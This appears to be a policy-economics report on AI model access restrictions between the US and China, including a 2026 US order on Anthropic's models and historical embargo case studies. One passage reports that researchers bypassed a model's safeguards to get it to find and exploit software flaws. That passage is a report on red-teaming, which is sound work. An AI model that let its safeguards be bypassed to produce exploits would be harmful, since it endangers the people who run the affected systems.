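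Judging by its accounts, Zhipu picked up little of that money in 2025. Mo and Chen report that its API revenue rose by 292% that year, to 190 million yuan. That is an increase of about 142 million yuan (roughly $20 million), and much of it probably had nothing to do with the cut-offs. The Information reports that Zhipu's revenue had already grown as much as fourfold in the first half of 2025, before Anthropic's rule, partly because DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese businesses and city governments keen to use AI. Anthropic's former customers may have gone to other Chinese developers, paid much lower prices, or found ways to keep using Claude. Zhipu's API requests rose by 400% in early 2026, but its figures don't show where the new customers came from.

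How much a cut-off hurts Chinese users depends on how soon they can get something as good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay*, treats the wait for an adequate substitute as random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment. The probability that a user is still waiting after a time t is then:

P = e^(−t/m)

Here m is the average time Chinese developers take to match an American model. If m is three months, a Chinese user has a 14% chance of still waiting for a match after six months. If m is eight months, the chance is 47%. So a cut-off matters more if CAISI's longer estimate of the gap is right than if Raschka's is.

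Cutting off access to American models should hurt Chinese developers more than Chinese users, because developers also want to learn from the models' answers. But the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found suggest that developers are also the most willing to evade a cut-off.

The US control on exporting model weights can't have had much effect, because the government never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026. Enforcing it would have changed little for China. The companies that own the best closed models already keep the weights secret for commercial reasons, and a licence requirement wouldn't stop spies from stealing them.

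### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to specific AI models for the first time. Three days earlier Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

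The legal basis was new and may not have been sound. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that officials relied partly on their power over emerging technologies and partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

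The dispute ended before the courts could settle it. On 26 June Lutnick exempted trusted partners that used Mythos 5, and on 30 June he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, with an extra filter that also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

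China lost almost nothing directly from the order, since Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese customers. The finding that prompted the order also didn't involve an ability unique to American models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. Anthropic had good reason to play down the finding, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

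Customers in friendly countries, who had no warning, lost the most. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises governments without a leading AI developer to protect themselves in several ways, including by keeping open-weight models in reserve, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### Did Chinese models gain from the order?

Use of Chinese models did jump that month. The main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, an article from Nikkei Asia, reports that Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens there in the last week of June. That was more than twice as many as at the end of May, and 78% more than American models. The figures cover OpenRouter's users everywhere, not just the US firms mentioned in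 the headline.

Much of that growth would probably have happened without the order. Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February and were far cheaper. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, said in June that it had cut its AI bill nearly in half, partly by switching to Chinese models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released its strong GLM-5.2 model within days of the order.

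Weekly market shares also make the order look less important. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of OpenRouter published on a personal website, concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The table adds up the study's figures for eight companies, five Chinese and three American.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
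| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

GLM gained share mostly from other Chinese models, and the combined Chinese share hardly changed. Even if every model missing from the table were Chinese, the Chinese share would have risen only from 67% to 71%. The zeros for GLM are also wrong, because an older version was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before it released Fable 5 to 5.6 trillion at the end of the month, because the whole marketplace had grown.

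OpenRouter is a poor guide to the wider market because it attracts programmers who want to switch between models, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) found that the four leading American developers' closed models fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, even though they handled almost three times as many tokens. A customer who routes easy work to a cheap Chinese model may still be spending more on American ones.

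Investors briefly expected Zhipu to benefit greatly from the order. Its shares rose by more than 30% on the first trading day afterwards, the same day it released GLM-5.2. A month later, they fell by 35% between 15 and 17 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Other events also affected markets that week, but competition from another Chinese developer seems to have mattered to Zhipu at least as much as anything Washington did.

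The order may have an effect too slow to appear in June's figures. A company that loses a model overnight has a reason to keep a second supplier or an open-weight backup. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that governments would look at French, Canadian and Chinese alternatives. Finding out how many did would require a survey of what large customers bought before and after June.

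### Limits on Chinese models abroad

Most foreign limits on Chinese models date from the months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the US Navy banned DeepSeek's app on "security and ethical" grounds. Texas barred it from state government devices that January, Australia from federal government systems in February, and the Czech Republic from public administration in July. Officials mainly feared that employees would send sensitive information to servers in China.

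Italy and South Korea also restricted the app for ordinary users. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request and resumed them in April after changing its terms.

These limits didn't stop Chinese models from spreading. Their share of the world market rose from 3% before R1 to 13% two months later, when several of the limits were new, according to RAND figures that *Quantitative Analysis* takes from Reuters. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by July 2026. But a ban that applies to government devices covers only a small part of any market, so it could stop all use among the people it covers and hardly change these totals. There seems to be no published comparison of those people's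 DeepSeek use before and after the bans.

A ban on an app is much easier to enforce than a ban on a model whose weights have been published. An app sends every question to its owner's servers, so a government can order app stores to remove the app and networks to block the servers. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own machines without contacting the developer. A government can still forbid its agencies and contractors to use the model, or order websites in its jurisdiction to stop hosting the weights. These measures would mostly affect organisations with lawyers and make later versions harder to get, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

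A local copy also avoids some of the problems that led to the bans. Users don't need to send data to China, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that the censorship in DeepSeek's own service seemed to disappear when people ran the model themselves. The model could still contain hidden weaknesses, which are hard to find by testing.

Bans on model weights would cost Chinese developers less revenue than bans on their apps and APIs, because people who run their own copies usually pay the developer nothing. But the developers would lose influence, because fewer programmers would build on their models, find faults in them and later recommend their paid services.

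Many cautious customers avoid Chinese models even without a ban. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier they can hold liable, and that Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Jin and colleagues found that American patents almost never mention Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss both in their papers. They suspect that company lawyers keep the names out. Publication delays could explain part of this, because patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months and Chinese models became popular later than Llama or ChatGPT.

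### China's barriers to foreign models

China keeps most foreign AI services out of its market. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of Chinese university students, lists Gemini, Claude and Copilot among the services Beijing has banned, and describes domestic products taking their place. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have also had to follow rules on political content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An American company would find it hard to comply without censoring its model.

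The blocking is patchy. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested one common method, in which a network gives a false answer or none when a computer looks up a website's address. It found signs of blocking for ChatGPT, the chatbot site Character.AI, two sites for comparing models and several image generators. OpenAI's main website and the addresses for its image and video tools were not blocked this way. RTÉ reports that some people in China use virtual private networks (VPNs) to reach ChatGPT and Claude. A foreign company can't build a mass-market business on such workarounds, though they may suit individual users such as students.

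Beijing's barriers probably helped Chinese developers more than OpenAI's cut-off did, mainly because they came first and affected far more people. By June 2024, before the cut-off took effect, China already had over a hundred AI models of its own, according to TechNode. Their developers had been competing for a very large public that couldn't easily use ChatGPT, while OpenAI's API had served a much smaller group of programmers.

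The current effect of these barriers is harder to judge, because either side's restrictions would be enough to keep American chatbots out of China. Beijing blocks Claude, for example, and Anthropic refuses to sell it there. Lifting only one side's restrictions would therefore change very little, but if both sides lifted theirs, Chinese developers could lose many of their customers.

Protection often makes companies complacent, but Chinese AI developers have had plenty of competition from each other. Zhipu ranked second in its market in 2024 with only 6.6% of the market's revenue, according to its draft listing document on the Hong Kong stock exchange's website. The Information describes a constant price war. Chinese developers got a large market without American rivals, but few made much money from it. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, more than six times its revenue from selling models.

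The barriers may also have helped Chinese open-weight models by making closed foreign ones inconvenient to use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) examined about 48,000 scientific papers that used AI models. Papers with a link to China made up about 40% of the sample but 60% of the growth in open-weight use, much of it involving Qwen. This is weak evidence about the barriers, because the study counted authors outside China as linked to China if they had Chinese names, and because researchers everywhere like models they can modify.

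### Would regulating American developers hand China the lead?

American politicians and AI companies often argue that safety laws would help China win. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country needed the ban to stay ahead of China, but it never became law.

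In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that this argument holds only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and going faster without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three claims, and disputes the first by citing figures that show the gap between American and Chinese models shrinking from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

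But a small gap also supports Abiri's opponents. If the American lead is only three months, a law that delays American companies by three months would erase it. Abiri's evidence that regulation doesn't slow innovation comes largely from environmental rules, which research has found to have small effects on competitiveness. Findings about cars and factories may not apply to AI, where a product can be out of date within months.

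Safety requirements can slow a developer by using up its resources or by making it wait. The first effect looks small. If a law forced American companies to spend 5% of their compute on safety tests, the setback would be about 6 to 10 days, based on the formula that converts a chip shortage into months of delay. That estimate leaves out the time of skilled staff, which may be scarcer than chips. Anthropic, for example, doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its release by moving them from other teams.

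Delayed releases could matter more. The 18-day order on Fable 5 lasted about a fifth as long as the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. But a company that can't release a model can still use it for research and start building the next one, so it loses sales before it loses its technical lead. A later release also delays Chinese developers who learn from the model's answers, so the gap in actual capability might stay about the same even as the gap between released models shrank. A law that made companies stop training, however, would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

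Chinese developers also face delays at home, because Beijing can hold back a public service until it passes a security assessment. China's 2023 rules don't cover services offered only abroad, so a Chinese company can publish model weights for foreigners before it has permission to launch a chatbot at home. Neither government publishes enough records of how long approvals take to show which one slows its developers more.

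### Laws that bind every seller

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models that pose what the law calls systemic risk must also run safety tests, report incidents and have stronger security. The law presumes such a risk if a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

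That threshold could favour efficient Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V3 took less than a third of that many operations to train. Developers that publish their weights are also exempt from some documentation duties if their models don't pose a systemic risk. The advantage shrinks as training runs grow, and officials can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

The fixed costs of complying with AI laws, however, weigh more heavily on Chinese developers. China's six leading AI firms earn, on average, about a thirtieth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so a legal team of the same cost would take up about 30 times as large a share of their AI revenue. A small developer might decide to stay out of Europe. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that even his company might leave the EU if the rules went too far, but it stayed.

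Privacy law probably restricts Chinese developers more than AI law does. Italy acted against DeepSeek under the same data-protection rules that apply to American companies, and its regulator temporarily stopped ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI restored the service within weeks by changing its notices and settings. A company that keeps Europeans' data in China has a harder problem, because it can't promise to refuse its own government's lawful demands for that data. It could store the data in Europe, or let a European company run its published weights and give up most of the revenue.

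## Which past embargoes strengthened the industries they targeted?

In five often-cited cases, it is hard to show that an embargo left the target country better off than continued trade would have. People who expect the chip controls to backfire can still point to embargoes that strengthened an industry, though not necessarily in the target country. Napoleon's blockade of Britain built up cotton spinning in France, and American satellite rules probably helped European manufacturers. China's cuts in rare-earth exports led foreign companies to invent ways of using less. A NATO embargo on steel pipe delayed a Soviet pipeline. China's record-breaking supercomputer of 2016 was probably well under way before the American ban that people often credit for it.

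### A stronger industry or a stronger country

An industry can gain from an embargo while the country around it loses. Suppose a country's weavers import a million kilograms of yarn a year at 4 francs a kilogram. An embargo ends the imports, and local spinners take over, selling 900,000 kilograms a year at 5 francs a kilogram. Their annual sales rise from nothing to 4.5 million francs, and because each kilogram costs them 4.80 francs to make, they earn a profit of 180,000 francs. But the weavers pay 900,000 francs more for the yarn they still buy, so the country is at least 720,000 francs a year worse off.

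The country can recover this loss if practice lets its spinners make yarn more cheaply than foreign ones. If local yarn costs 3.50 francs after nine years, and weavers again buy a million kilograms, they save 500,000 francs a year. Recovering the loss then takes another 13 years, even ignoring interest. If local yarn never becomes cheaper than imports, the country never recovers the money, however large its spinning industry grows. It could still gain if spinning taught skills that other industries needed, or if it badly needed its own supply in wartime.

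The table applies both tests to the five cases, comparing each outcome with what continued trade would probably have brought.

| Embargo | Industry that may have gained | Stronger than with continued trade? | Target country better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's blockade, 1806–13 | French cotton spinning | Yes, in size | No. The target was Britain, and France lost too |
| NATO pipe embargo, 1962–66 | Soviet pipemaking | Possibly | Probably not |
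| US satellite rules, from 1999 | European satellite makers | Probably | Probably not. China regained a few launches |
| US refusal of Intel chips, 2015 | Chinese supercomputer chips | Possibly | Not in the first few years |
| China's rare-earth cuts, 2010–15 | Foreign industries that use rare earths | Probably, relative to other industries | Probably not, but the loss was small |

### French cotton and the blockade of Britain

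In November 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the territory he controlled, hoping to ruin Britain by closing its export markets. French weavers lost access to British cotton yarn because their own government kept it out. The blockade therefore resembles Beijing's refusal to let in Nvidia's H200s more than Washington's refusal to sell them. Britain's own export controls banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843.

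In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. The French government sent spies to copy British machines and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. Even so, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London when the blockade began.

The number of mechanised spindles, each of which spins one thread, rose from about 380,000 in 1803 to 1.4 million in 1812. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, tested whether the blockade caused this growth by using large regional differences in how well it worked. Napoleon's troops controlled much of the northern coast, but the British navy dominated the Mediterranean, and after Spain rebelled in 1808, smugglers could bring British goods over the Pyrenees. Northern France was therefore much better protected from British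 yarn than southern France.

A 2015 draft by Juhász explains how she measured this protection. She used a shipping newspaper, Lloyd's List, to work out which ports British traders used, then calculated the shortest route from London to each French department, or administrative district. Because sea transport was so cheap, a kilometre by sea counted as only 0.15 kilometres by land. On average, the effective distance rose from 379 kilometres before the wars to 1,055 during them. She then estimated:

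S = α + δ + γ ln D

S is the number of spindles per thousand people, and D is the effective distance to London. α allows for each department's permanent traits, and δ for changes that affected every department. Her estimate of γ is about 33, so doubling that distance added about 23 spindles per thousand people. The average department had only slightly more than that in total in 1812.

Her checks make other explanations less likely. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, did not shift towards the protected areas. The result also held after she allowed for access to coal, rivers, cities and universities.

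The comparison between departments shows where spinning grew, but not how much the blockade added to the national total. Spinning declined in every department along the Spanish border, and some northern mills may have taken customers from southern ones. Evidence about the total comes mainly from historians. O'Rourke (2005), in *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, reads the two leading historians of the blockade as doubting that French spinning would have grown at all if France had kept the low tariffs of its 1786 treaty with Britain.

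The gains in French cotton spinning lasted. Juhász estimates that each extra spindle in 1812 led to two or three more in the same department in 1840, and five or six in 1887. Firms in departments with more spinning were also more productive in 1840. Before the wars, France imported more cotton goods than it exported, but by 1828 they made up 7.5% of its exports.

Still, French spinners didn't catch up with British ones. In the critique *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out that France kept banning British textiles until 1860. In the late 1850s, a French spinning worker produced about 40% as much as a British one. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more, although French wages were more than a third lower. Pseudoerasmus suspects that decades of protection helped keep the industry backward.

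In a reply that Pseudoerasmus quotes, Juhász accepts that French cloth couldn't compete with British cloth, but finds it hard to see how France would have moved into factory production so early without the blockade. Juhász and Pseudoerasmus are mostly answering different questions. The blockade probably gave France a much larger cotton industry than free trade would have, but it was still far behind Britain's half a century later.

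French consumers and weavers paid for this growth. O'Rourke estimates that the disruption of trade between 1807 and 1814 cost France the equivalent of 3% to 4% of its income each year, about twice Britain's loss. Much of that loss came from the British navy cutting France off from sugar, coffee and raw cotton, rather than from the ban on British goods. A narrower measure of the ban's effect is the price of textiles, which rose by about 20% relative to wheat during the blockade.

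Spinning may have made up for some of this later. Juhász found that departments where the blockade had expanded spinning had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but the advantage had faded by 1896. The blockade therefore strengthened the French cotton industry, but a comparison between departments can't show whether France as a whole benefited.

Juhász is cautious about applying the result today. In *Testing the infant-industry argument* (American Economic Association, 2018), she points out that multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world, so countries may catch up much faster without protection. Her warning is less relevant to China because the chip controls partly block such transfers. But SMIC cannot get an EUV machine as easily as French spinners could get copies of British machines, which were cheap and could be built with the help of British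 workers.

### Wide steel pipe for the Soviet Union

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had large new oilfields between the Volga and the Urals and wanted to pipe the oil to Eastern Europe. It had to import large amounts of wide steel pipe to finish the system (Cantoni 2017, *What's in a pipe?*). In 1961 American officials proposed that NATO members stop selling this pipe to the Soviets. According to Cantoni, they hoped to delay the pipeline because they feared cheap Soviet oil would make Western Europe dependent on Moscow.

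NATO adopted the embargo in 1962, but many of its members disliked it, and Britain strongly opposed it. West Germany cancelled a Soviet order worth $20 million, but rebellious members of parliament found enough votes to reverse the cancellation, according to Time. The American diplomat Thompson called the wisdom of the original decision "debatable" in *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)*, but argued that giving way would damage relations within NATO.

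Soviet planners were already trying to make wider pipe at home. *Modernization of the USSR Pipe Industry in the 1950s* (Zapariy and Zaitseva, 2025) describes how the authorities reorganised the industry as the country switched to larger pipes that could withstand higher pressure. In 1963 a factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, began making pipe about a metre wide. The Druzhba pipeline was due to open fully in 1963 and was complete by September 1964.

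The embargo therefore caused a delay of about a year, as its supporters wanted, though they had perhaps hoped for a longer one. It probably also made the work at Chelyabinsk more urgent. But the Soviet Union had a strong reason to make wide pipe anyway, since it was planning thousands of kilometres of pipeline, and it had begun modernising its factories before the embargo.

Soviet pipemakers had apparently still not caught up when NATO lifted the embargo in 1966. In 1970 the Soviet Union agreed to supply West Germany with natural gas in return for wide pipe, which it would have had little reason to do if it could make enough good pipe cheaply. The embargo may have left the country with more pipemaking capacity than it would otherwise have had, but it mostly seems to have recovered from a delay, at extra cost.

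### American satellites and European rivals

In 1999, after American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, the United States moved commercial satellites back onto its munitions list, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Responsibility for satellites had already moved between the Commerce and State Departments several times, according to The Space Review. ITAR also covered components, so a European satellite with American parts needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket, and Washington almost never gave it.

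US satellite export controls targeted China, but European companies gained from them. These companies already made good satellites, and France's Alcatel had about 10% of the world market in 1998. In 2002 Alcatel began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no ITAR-controlled parts. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) reports that the company's successor, Thales Alenia Space, was building one for the Indonesian operator Indosat, due to launch on a Chinese Long March rocket in 2009. Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite equipment, told the magazine that it had also reduced its use of American parts because licences took too long.

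There is no agreed figure for the market share American companies lost. Estimates appear in Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006), CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, and reports from Flight International, Satellite Today (2000) and the journalism site Issue Number One.

| Where the figures appear | US share before | US share after | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
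| Satellite Today, 2006 | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) | 40% |
| CSIS | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 35% |
| Flight International | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) | 40% |
| Satellite Today, 2000 | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | 49% |
| Issue Number One | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) | 67% |

The five figures differ on the starting point, but three imply that American companies lost 35% to 40% of their earlier share. The largest fall, from 75% to 25%, comes from an industry association that wanted looser rules. It compares two single years, which is a poor method for satellites because companies order so few.

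In 2000, for example, American companies won 13 orders and European companies won 16. The American share was 45%, but a single order could shift it by more than three percentage points. Bad luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, because if each of the 29 orders had an independent 75% chance of going to an American company, the chance of the Americans winning 13 or fewer would be about one in 2,000. Orders aren't fully independent, since one customer may buy several satellites, but something had probably changed.

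It is less clear that the export rules caused U.S. satellite makers' decline in 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, an industry study attributed most of the decline to the rules. But Alcatel didn't start marketing ITAR-free satellites until 2002, so competition from those satellites can't explain it, although licence delays might. European companies were also becoming more competitive, and demand for satellites was falling.

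The Space Review gives a more direct estimate, based on interviews with satellite executives. They thought American manufacturers had lost three to six contracts outside China since 1999 because customers wanted to avoid the rules. Including lost Chinese business, the cost was between $2.5 billion and $6 billion. But three to six contracts over several years can't account for a 30-point fall in a market where the Americans and Europeans won 29 orders in 2000 alone. Alcatel's share had doubled to over 20% by 2004, and the rules probably explain some, but not all, of that gain.

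The American rules probably left European manufacturers stronger than they would otherwise have been, but it isn't clear that China gained. China could launch a few European satellites that contained no controlled parts, but if it had kept its access, its rockets could also have competed to launch American ones. The case is still a warning for Washington, because buyers outside China may also look for chips that don't need an American licence.

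### Intel processors and Sunway TaihuLight

In 2014 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, which ran entirely on Intel processors. Its owners planned to double its peak speed to 110 petaflops in 2015 using more of the same chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship them. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused.

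In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, alleging that Tianhe-2 and an older supercomputer had supported "nuclear explosive activities" (CIO, *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*). Horst Simon, a supercomputer expert at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predicted that the ban would give China more reason to develop its own technology (China Daily, *Experts blast US for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China*, 2015).

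He soon seemed to be right. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test and used only Chinese-designed processors. It had roughly 41,000 of these processors, called SW26010s, each with 260 cores.

But TaihuLight appeared less than two years after the letter to Intel and 16 months after the US added the four institutions to the Entity List. A new high-end processor usually takes at least three years to design and manufacture, and TaihuLight's builders then had to install the chips and get them working together. There seems to be no public record of when they finished the design, but on any normal timetable they must have started it before August 2014.

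The engineers also had experience building a large machine around a Chinese processor. Their Sunway BlueLight supercomputer had been running since 2011, more than three years before the ban. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* noted at the time that Chinese chips already powered several supercomputers, including BlueLight. The article calls BlueLight's chip a Loongson, but it was a ShenWei, from the same family as the SW26010.

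The supercomputing centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight wasn't one of the four institutions that the Commerce Department listed in 2015. The ban may have persuaded officials to spend more on the project or finish it sooner, but it almost certainly wasn't the reason they started it.

The ban was meant to stop the upgrade of Tianhe-2, but the machine's engineers replaced some of its Intel chips with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine had a peak speed of about 100 petaflops and entered the world rankings in 2018, about three years later than planned.

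If China had kept its access to Intel's chips, in the summer of 2016 it could have had both TaihuLight, with a peak speed of 125 petaflops, and a Tianhe-2 upgraded to 110 petaflops. Instead it had TaihuLight and the old 55-petaflop Tianhe-2, so its two fastest supercomputers had about 23% less combined computing power. The engineers who lost their supplier found a substitute, as Huawei's did after 2019, and China gained an accelerator it might not otherwise have developed. The ban could have helped the industry in the long run if that accelerator led to better chips later, but TaihuLight's speed is not evidence that the ban helped.

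### China's rare-earth cuts

Manufacturers use small amounts of rare earths in magnets, catalysts, batteries and lasers. In 2009 China mined 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and that September it stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China dropped the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

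New mines were slow to replace the Chinese supply. Mountain Pass in California, once the main source of rare earths, soon shut down again when its owner went bankrupt, and didn't resume work until 2018. An Australian company's processing plant in Malaysia opened in 2013. Manufacturers that used rare earths and already had strong research departments in Japan, Europe and the United States responded faster. One South Korean company, for example, applied for a patent on a position sensor that didn't need a rare-earth magnet, citing the higher price.

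Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured this response across the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. They scored each industry's exposure to the cuts:

Exposure = Σ (use of each metal × difficulty of replacing it)

An industry is highly exposed if it needs a lot of a metal with few good substitutes, such as dysprosium. Alfaro and colleagues compared highly exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after 2010. They used a language model to find patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them, and to match each patent to an industry.

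Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents after the cuts. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. If that continued from 2010 to 2018, its exports would end up about 3% higher than otherwise. Productivity also grew faster in the exposed industries. The effect on exports was strongest in Japan, while the estimate for the United States was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

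Demand for electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare-earth magnets, was growing over the same years, so some of the exposed industries might have done well anyway. Alfaro and colleagues accounted for subsidies, demand and each industry's total patents. They also found no similar increase in the same industries in China, where rare earths stayed cheap. A worldwide green boom should have helped those industries too. New patents per year fell back after China lifted its quotas. These checks make it likely that the cuts caused much of the extra research. The firms responded much like the Chinese manufacturers affected by the 2007 US rule.

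The statistical results only compare industries with each other, so they don't establish that China helped its rivals and hurt itself. If the cuts reduced exports by 1% in exposed industries and by 4% in all others, the exposed industries would appear to have gained three points even though exports had fallen in every industry.

Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade to estimate the overall effect of China's rare earth export cuts. In the model, economic output falls by 0.013% to 0.029% in the rest of the world and rises by 0.056% in China. New technology reduced the foreign losses by about two-thirds, and without it China's gain would have been 0.15%. These results give little support to the idea that the target countries ended up ahead, although the model treats China as the only supplier of rare earths and so leaves out any benefit from new mines elsewhere.

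The result is more encouraging for companies that use a scarce input than for those trying to produce it. Carmakers could use their existing laboratories to design motors that needed less dysprosium, much as DeepSeek redesigned its software to suit slower chips. Replacing China's mines and refineries was harder. China still does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing, and in April 2025 it again restricted exports of several rare earths and magnets. It would have had little reason to do so if its customers no longer needed them.

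## Which past embargoes held their targets back, and what made the difference?

Embargoes have most clearly held back targets that needed complex equipment, didn't know how to make it, and faced a few suppliers who acted together. Western controls probably helped keep Soviet computers years behind American ones, although the Soviet economic system held them back more. US export restrictions in 2018 stopped the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua before it could start mass production, and export bans cut output at Russian firms after 2022. Of the current restrictions on China, controls on chipmaking equipment look most like these cases and bans on AI models least.

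### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

In 1951 Soviet engineers finished the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, only two years after Britain's first, as Goodman recounts in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). By then the United States and its allies had set up CoCom, a committee that agreed which goods its members would withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994, and its lists covered computers, telecoms equipment and machine tools, according to the history *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

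Much of the early Soviet lag was self-inflicted. Goodman argues that the Soviet armed forces could have had better computers sooner if they had pushed for them, and that Soviet limits on foreign travel kept specialists from learning abroad. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of their most important early computer and its successor in about 15 years, while IBM built over 14,000 machines of one series between 1960 and 1963. The embargo may have encouraged Soviet isolation. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that Soviet technology policy changed in the 1960s in response to Western controls.

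By the mid-1960s Soviet planners wanted a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so that a railway yard or factory could move to a bigger machine without rewriting its software. Their first attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and probably never reached 1,000 machines. IBM's System/360 family, launched at about the same time, passed 35,000 by 1970. In December 1967 Moscow announced a new family, Ryad, and after arguments with its allies it adopted IBM's design for the machines.

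The main attraction of building IBM-compatible machines was software, because they could run for nothing the programs that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars writing. Western governments had no practical way to keep these programs from the Soviet bloc, because thousands of IBM customers around the world had copies and several bloc countries had legally bought IBM machines. The hardware was much harder to reproduce. Soviet and East European engineers matched what IBM's machines did but not their parts, and Goodman estimates that this took them as long as IBM had taken to develop the originals. A secret CIA memo from the time, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, describes the project as "in serious trouble" and at least three years late.

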